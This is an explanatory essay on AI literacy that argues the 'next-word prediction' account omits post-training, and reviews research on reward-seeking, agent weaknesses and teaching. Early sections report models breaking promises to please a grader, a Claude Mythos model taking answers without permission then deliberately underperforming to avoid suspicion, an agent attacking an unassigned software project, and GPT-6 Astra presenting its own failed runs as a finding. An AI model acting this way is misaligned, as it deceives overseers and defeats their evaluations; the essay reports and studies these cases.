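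Post-training adds a risk that the explanation gives no reason to expect. In reinforcement learning, a model can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by learning what the grader (usually an automatic program) checks and tailoring its output to that.

A model that seeks reward usually behaves like one that does what its developers want, because developers try to reward what they want. The two behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when there is no grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The program's answers looked right on images like those it was trained on.

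The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model what the grader rewards might not work, because a capable model could recognise the test. So they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. None of the documents describes how a model behaves, so neither copy has any behaviour to imitate.

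They did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, saved during the same reinforcement learning run. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
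| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the preferences of OpenAI's leaders would have done the opposite and kept its promise when they preferred honesty. The later version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, which is worrying because its honesty then depended on what it had learned would earn a high score.

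Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were more likely to follow the grader over users, developers and even an invented European law. The balance changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning just made the model easier to influence in general.

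These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to any chatbot on sale, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues also studied a different model from the one that attacked the software project, so their results don't explain AISI's incident. But they mention signs of the same tendency in more recent models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

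The researchers used ordinary next-token training to give the model beliefs about what the grader rewards, and earlier reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to act on them. A learner who has heard only about text prediction would understand how the model got those beliefs but not why it would act on them.

A model that aims for high scores may also do well on safety tests, so a developer who sees good behaviour during a test can't tell whether it will continue when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what a grader rewards helps on almost any task.

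### What agents still do badly

This doesn't mean that AI systems can do everything a skilled person can. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models real tasks from its own work and marks the results as it would mark an employee's. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

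Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% still meant a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. When asked to run a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

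*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a new set of six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also favored their own output over better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

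METR found a similar contrast between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier, models were clearly below it.

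The writer Ramez Naam thinks charts based on benchmarks have badly misled people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-hour task on a chart would therefore correspond to a one-hour task at OpenAI. Naam extrapolated from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own measurements, so the comparison is better evidence against extending the METR trend than against the trend itself. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

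Learners who expect an agent to make strange mistakes on open-ended work will often be right, and the next-word explanation may encourage them to expect this. But it gives them a poor reason. An agent writes one token at a time both when it finishes a long programming task and when it draws an unreadable chart, so writing this way can't explain why it succeeds at one and fails at the other. A better guide to how well an agent will do is how easily developers can check the answer, since reinforcement learning works best where they can.

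The weaknesses also don't limit how much harm these systems can do. An agent that is mediocre at planning research may be very good at finding faults in software, and an attack only has to succeed once. Some weaknesses also disappear quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

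### Complacency and distraction

People who dislike the phrase "just autocomplete" worry that it makes the public and politicians complacent. They think someone who thinks of an AI system as a text completer will see no reason to ask who supervises it or what happens if it resists correction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make neural networks practical, made part of this case in a 2023 interview with *60 Minutes*. He agreed that language models predict the next word but thought it was crazy to conclude that they aren't intelligent, since, in his view, predicting well requires understanding the sentence. He also warned that such systems might one day escape human control.

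Besides its assumption about machines, the argument assumes that people who believe a model has no mind will be relaxed about AI, and some prominent critics of language models don't fit that assumption. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous, are among the most persistent critics of the harm that AI companies do. The belief may instead affect which harms seem possible. Biased decisions, fraud and stolen work require only a company or a user who behaves badly. An agent attacking a project nobody told it to attack is much harder to reconcile with the idea of a machine that completes sentences, so any complacency is most likely to concern that kind of risk.

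Bender, Gebru and two co-authors of the parrots paper have the opposite worry. In 2023 they responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development and warned of powerful digital minds. They argued that such warnings make companies' products sound more powerful than they are and draw attention away from harm the companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic media.

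Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Those participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

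Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that concern about one kind of harm doesn't simply replace concern about another, at least right after people read a few headlines. They don't show whether talk of catastrophe takes up legislators' time or research money, which is a large part of Bender and Gebru's objection. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the dangers people read about, not the explanation of how AI works, so their results can't show whether the next-word explanation makes anyone complacent.

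The explanation may also protect people from taking a chatbot's affection seriously. A teenager who knows that "I missed you" came from a list of probabilities has a reason to doubt that the chatbot missed them. How much this helps is unclear, since Chen and colleagues' machine video left people liking language models more.

The best argument for plain mechanical language is that it keeps attention on the people responsible. In coverage of the AISI incident, MLex's summary and Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, both describe the models as having gone "rogue", which puts the focus on the models. A more careful account would name the institute that gave them internet access and switched off filters, and the companies that chose what to reward in training. It would also have to mention that nobody at the institute or the companies told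 Claude Mythos 5 to attack the project. Someone who knows only about next-word prediction can understand the part about the filters, but will find it hard to see how training could have produced an attack that nobody asked for.

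## What would a short but more accurate explanation say?

The main fault of the next-word explanation is that it omits what developers do after pretraining. A better one can keep the part about prediction, but it has to add this later work and leave out conclusions about truth and understanding that don't follow from prediction. Several short explanations already do part of this.

### Explanations that go further

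Bergstrom and West explain flattery by adding RLHF, which they describe as teaching machines "what humans want to hear". But they leave out training that rewards answers a program has checked. A learner who has heard only about pleasing people would expect further training to make chatbots more charming, not better at mathematics. LEARN Quebec's *Why AI Literacy Can't Be Left to Chance* (2026) has the same gap and goes further, telling teachers that chatbots are "designed to please rather than to be accurate", although developers train them for both.

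Sanderson and Sun call RLHF "just as important" as pretraining. They also explain most clearly how a text predictor can hold a conversation. In their example, somebody in a film script asks an AI assistant a question, but the page with the reply is missing. A machine that predicts the next word can write the reply by predicting, one word at a time, what such an assistant would say. Sanderson and Sun write that this is "exactly what's happening" in a chatbot, which is truer of a base model than of one that reinforcement learning has changed. They don't discuss truth, uncertainty or automatically checked rewards.

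The University of Central Florida (UCF) calls a language model a "word predictor" on its course page and omits post-training. It explains mistakes better, warning that hallucinations are "unmarked", meaning that nothing in the text shows which statements are false. UCF adds that models assert their claims without hesitation, which is out of date for chatbots that often decline to answer, such as Gemini 4 Argon. It also tells students that "thinking" models avoid most hallucinations by double-checking their output. That is useful, but a student who has just learned that a model is a word predictor will wonder how it can check anything.

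Hi, Bot's *Language models guess the next piece*, a lesson for children aged 8 to 16, improves on many longer explanations by including the word "first". It teaches that a model is "first trained" to guess text, so a child can tell that something else follows. It also explains that guessing well pushes the model to pick up facts and "patterns of reasoning", using the example of what a reader would need to understand to guess the last word of a mystery novel. The lesson doesn't describe the later training or mention false answers. Its explanation is 64 words long, so it could be made more accurate without adding much text.

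### Two drafts

A corrected version needs four facts:

- Most chatbots write one token at a time.
- The model learned first from text and then from scored answers.
- It holds some information about what is true and about its own uncertainty, but doesn't reliably act on it.
- Fluent writing is no evidence that an answer is right.

For adults, these fit into 61 words:

> Most chatbots write one small piece of text at a time. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then to write answers that people or programs score highly. The model has some information about what is true and when it may be wrong but doesn't always use it, and its false answers can sound as convincing as true ones.

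A version for children can be 27 words long:

> A chatbot writes bit by bit. People trained it with lots of writing, then with scores for its answers. It can sound sure and still be wrong.

| Adults' version | Children's version | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "write one small piece of text at a time" | "writes bit by bit" | A chatbot finds its answer by looking through its training text |
| "first train the model to predict existing text, then" | "with lots of writing, then" | Developers train chatbots only to predict text |
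| "answers that people or programs score highly" | "scores for its answers" | Everything a chatbot does comes from the internet |
| "some information about what is true" | Left out | A chatbot has no sense of truth |
| "and when it may be wrong" | Left out | A chatbot can't tell when it is wrong |
| "but doesn't always use it" | Left out | If the model has the right information, the answer will be right |
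| "A false answer can sound as convincing as a true one" | "can sound sure and still be wrong" | A confident answer is probably correct |

The word "most" allows for diffusion models. The children's version omits the sentence about truth because a young child may not be able to distinguish having information from knowing something. The omission does little harm because nothing in the version contradicts that sentence. The version includes "People trained it" because, as Jane Waite says, children should know who is responsible for the chatbot.

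Neither draft mentions planning, reasoning or understanding, and a short explanation doesn't need to. In Goethe-Institut's *The Next-Word Machine*, an activity for children aged 7 to 11, the children vote on each word of a sentence, then hear that they wrote it without planning the whole sentence at the start. That is true of the game, but it could wrongly suggest that chatbots never plan ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before it began the line. The activity ends with a more careful lesson, that natural-sounding language is "not proof that the system understands", which a teacher can say without settling whether the system does.

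The drafts also don't explain why chatbots make things up. A teacher with room for another sentence could add that training often gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. An opinion article in Education Week (2025) makes this point to teachers in one sentence, so it isn't too technical for a course. The article then concludes that chatbots' confident answers are "frequently wrong", which is too strong because how often they are wrong depends on the chatbot and the question.

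### What the extra words cost

People can repeat the five words "It predicts the next word" to someone else, but they won't memorise a 61-word explanation. A learner who remembers only the opening of the adults' version will still remember something true that includes no conclusion about what chatbots can't do. If a teacher has time for only one sentence, the last one is the most useful.

The phrase "has some information about what is true" may also lead people to imagine a mind. It is safer than "knows what is true", since a thermometer has information about the temperature without knowing anything, but some learners will take the two phrases to mean the same thing. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think the risk is modest. Across more than 2,000 interactions, people who found a model warm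 or good at understanding their feelings and thoughts tended to see it as more human-like. How competent they found it predicted their trust in it, but not how human-like it seemed. These are correlations from conversations with chatbots, so they don't show how people would react to a sentence in a lesson. But they suggest that a teacher can describe a model as capable without making it seem like a person, as long as the lesson doesn't also present it as a friend.

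The biggest drawback may be preparation time. Once a teacher mentions scores, pupils will ask who gives them and why, and the materials that explain this are often hard. The University of Delaware's *Learning with AI* has one short account of training with human feedback, attached to a research paper in a reading list that it calls "admittedly advanced". For a less technical introduction, it refers people to Code.org's videos. Day of AI's *The Brain Behind the Bot*, a school unit on chatbots, has four lessons and takes four to five hours. A teacher using the drafts would need something in between, perhaps a page of notes with two example answers for the class to score.

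The notes would stay accurate longer without lists of what chatbots can and can't do. Ross (2026), in *What Should Students Understand About How AI Thinks?*, argues that students must keep updating their expectations because companies release new models so often.

### Lessons from the planetary atom

Science teachers have argued for decades about a similar simplification, the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances, rather like planets. In the later Schrödinger model, an electron is a cloud of probability with no fixed distance from the nucleus. *Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (2017), a review of research, reports that students tend to hold on to the planetary picture because it fits how they already think the world works.

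The German researchers Fischler and Lichtfeldt concluded that teachers should avoid the Bohr model after comparing 11 school courses that left it out with 14 ordinary ones. Asked why atoms are stable, 68% of students in the courses without the model mentioned the uncertainty principle of quantum physics, compared with 7% in the others. *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* (McKagan, Perkins and Wieman, 2007) replies that the courses may have differed in many other ways that Fischler and Lichtfeldt didn't describe.

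McKagan and colleagues taught the Bohr and Schrödinger models to engineering students at the University of Colorado, then asked them on the final exam to describe a hydrogen atom. In the first two semesters, the course covered the early models, spent about five weeks on other material and then introduced Schrödinger's model without saying much about how it improved on the earlier ones. In those semesters, 23% and 29% of students used only the Bohr model. After the teachers connected the models and had students compare them, only 13% to 16% used the Bohr model alone, and 76% to 80% used Schrödinger's.

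The comparison isn't perfect, because a different instructor taught the later semesters. The study also had no group that never learned the Bohr model, since the researchers couldn't persuade any colleague to leave it out. It therefore shows that most students can get past a simplification, but it doesn't show that the simplification does no harm. It also suggests that it helps to teach where the simple model fails and how the better one deals with those failures.

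Next-word prediction should be easier to build on than the Bohr model, because most chatbots do write one token at a time and pretraining does reward prediction. The Bohr model is wrong to show electrons travelling in fixed circles. Even so, the University of Waterloo's *Know the limit and teach within it!*, written for chemistry teachers, warns against telling a class, "So we throw this model out and get a new one!" A teacher who has already taught next-word prediction can keep it and explain the training that follows pretraining, for example by having the class compare a base model's and a chatbot's replies to the same question.

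In another way, AI literacy courses are in a worse position. The Colorado students had a whole semester to move beyond the Bohr model, while many people will have only one lesson on chatbots. If that lesson says that a chatbot only predicts words and so understands nothing, no later course will correct it. The same lesson therefore has to cover the explanation's limits, which is why "first" and "then" matter so much in the drafts.

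### Evidence from learners

Nobody has tested the two drafts, and no experiment described here compares a short explanation that includes post-training with the next-word explanation alone. The closest work, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), presents a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. They predict tokens, imitate example answers and then choose between two answers according to a reward. A display shows how their loss or reward changes after each choice.

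The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a featured hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, after adjustment for differences in background. Counts in the paper imply that the chatbots persuaded about 48% of the tutorial group and 59% of the video group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

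This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that learning about post-training caused the improvement. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and persuasion, which the video didn't, and the result only just reached statistical significance. No real money was at stake. People also resisted the charity and the hotel somewhat more, so the tutorial may have made them harder to persuade in general rather than better judges of when to agree. The tutorial also taught that hallucinations come from "noisy or imperfect data", so a lesson can cover post-training and still wrongly blame only bad data.

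*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) reports on 162 first-year computing students in Finland who trained a tiny language model in a web browser. Before and after the exercise, the students explained why language models sometimes write false things. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had failed to search the web properly, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

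Pope and Tedre count both changes as progress. The first clearly is, although there was no control group. The second is more doubtful, because many students wrote that the model had too little data or training. That is a good explanation for a model with a few million parameters but a poor one for a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens. The students had watched a model learn from text but had never seen anyone score its answers. Clerc and colleagues' workshop combined an explanation with practice in judging answers, so we can't tell from it what effect the explanation had on its own.

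### Teaching people to check instead

A course could also say very little about how chatbots work and spend its time on checking information instead. Better evidence supports this approach, though most of it concerns websites. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) studied a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website and search for what others say about it before reading further. Trained teachers in an American city gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and their students became significantly better than a comparison group at judging whether online material was credible.

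Chatbots make this harder because an answer may come with no source to investigate. Sources seem to help when they are provided. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson that applies lateral reading to chatbots' answers.

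"Check everything" is a weaker habit to teach. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that as models improve, students who check will rarely find mistakes and will learn that checking is a waste of time. If 2% of answers are wrong and a student's checks catch half of those, a student who checks five answers a week will find a mistake about once every 20 weeks. Rowe has no experiment to support the prediction, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. He would teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends matching the effort spent on checking to the tool and the task, and separately checking every reference that a general-purpose chatbot supplies.

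Knowing where a model fails would help people choose, but this is hard to teach. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5, an old model. Eighteen got better at predicting its mistakes. The accuracy of people's predictions rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the warnings to questions that the warnings didn't fit.

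Checking a chatbot's answer also requires subject knowledge. Hendrick argues in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?* that nobody can think critically about a topic without knowing something about it. A history teacher who shows pupils how to check a claim about a treaty may therefore help them more than a general lesson on AI would.

The strongest case for keeping some explanation of how chatbots work is that it gives people a reason to check a chatbot's answers, especially if they thought it copied them from a database. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* teaches how chatbots produce information and then has students investigate a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. In a one-hour lesson, the explanation could take five minutes and the investigation the rest.
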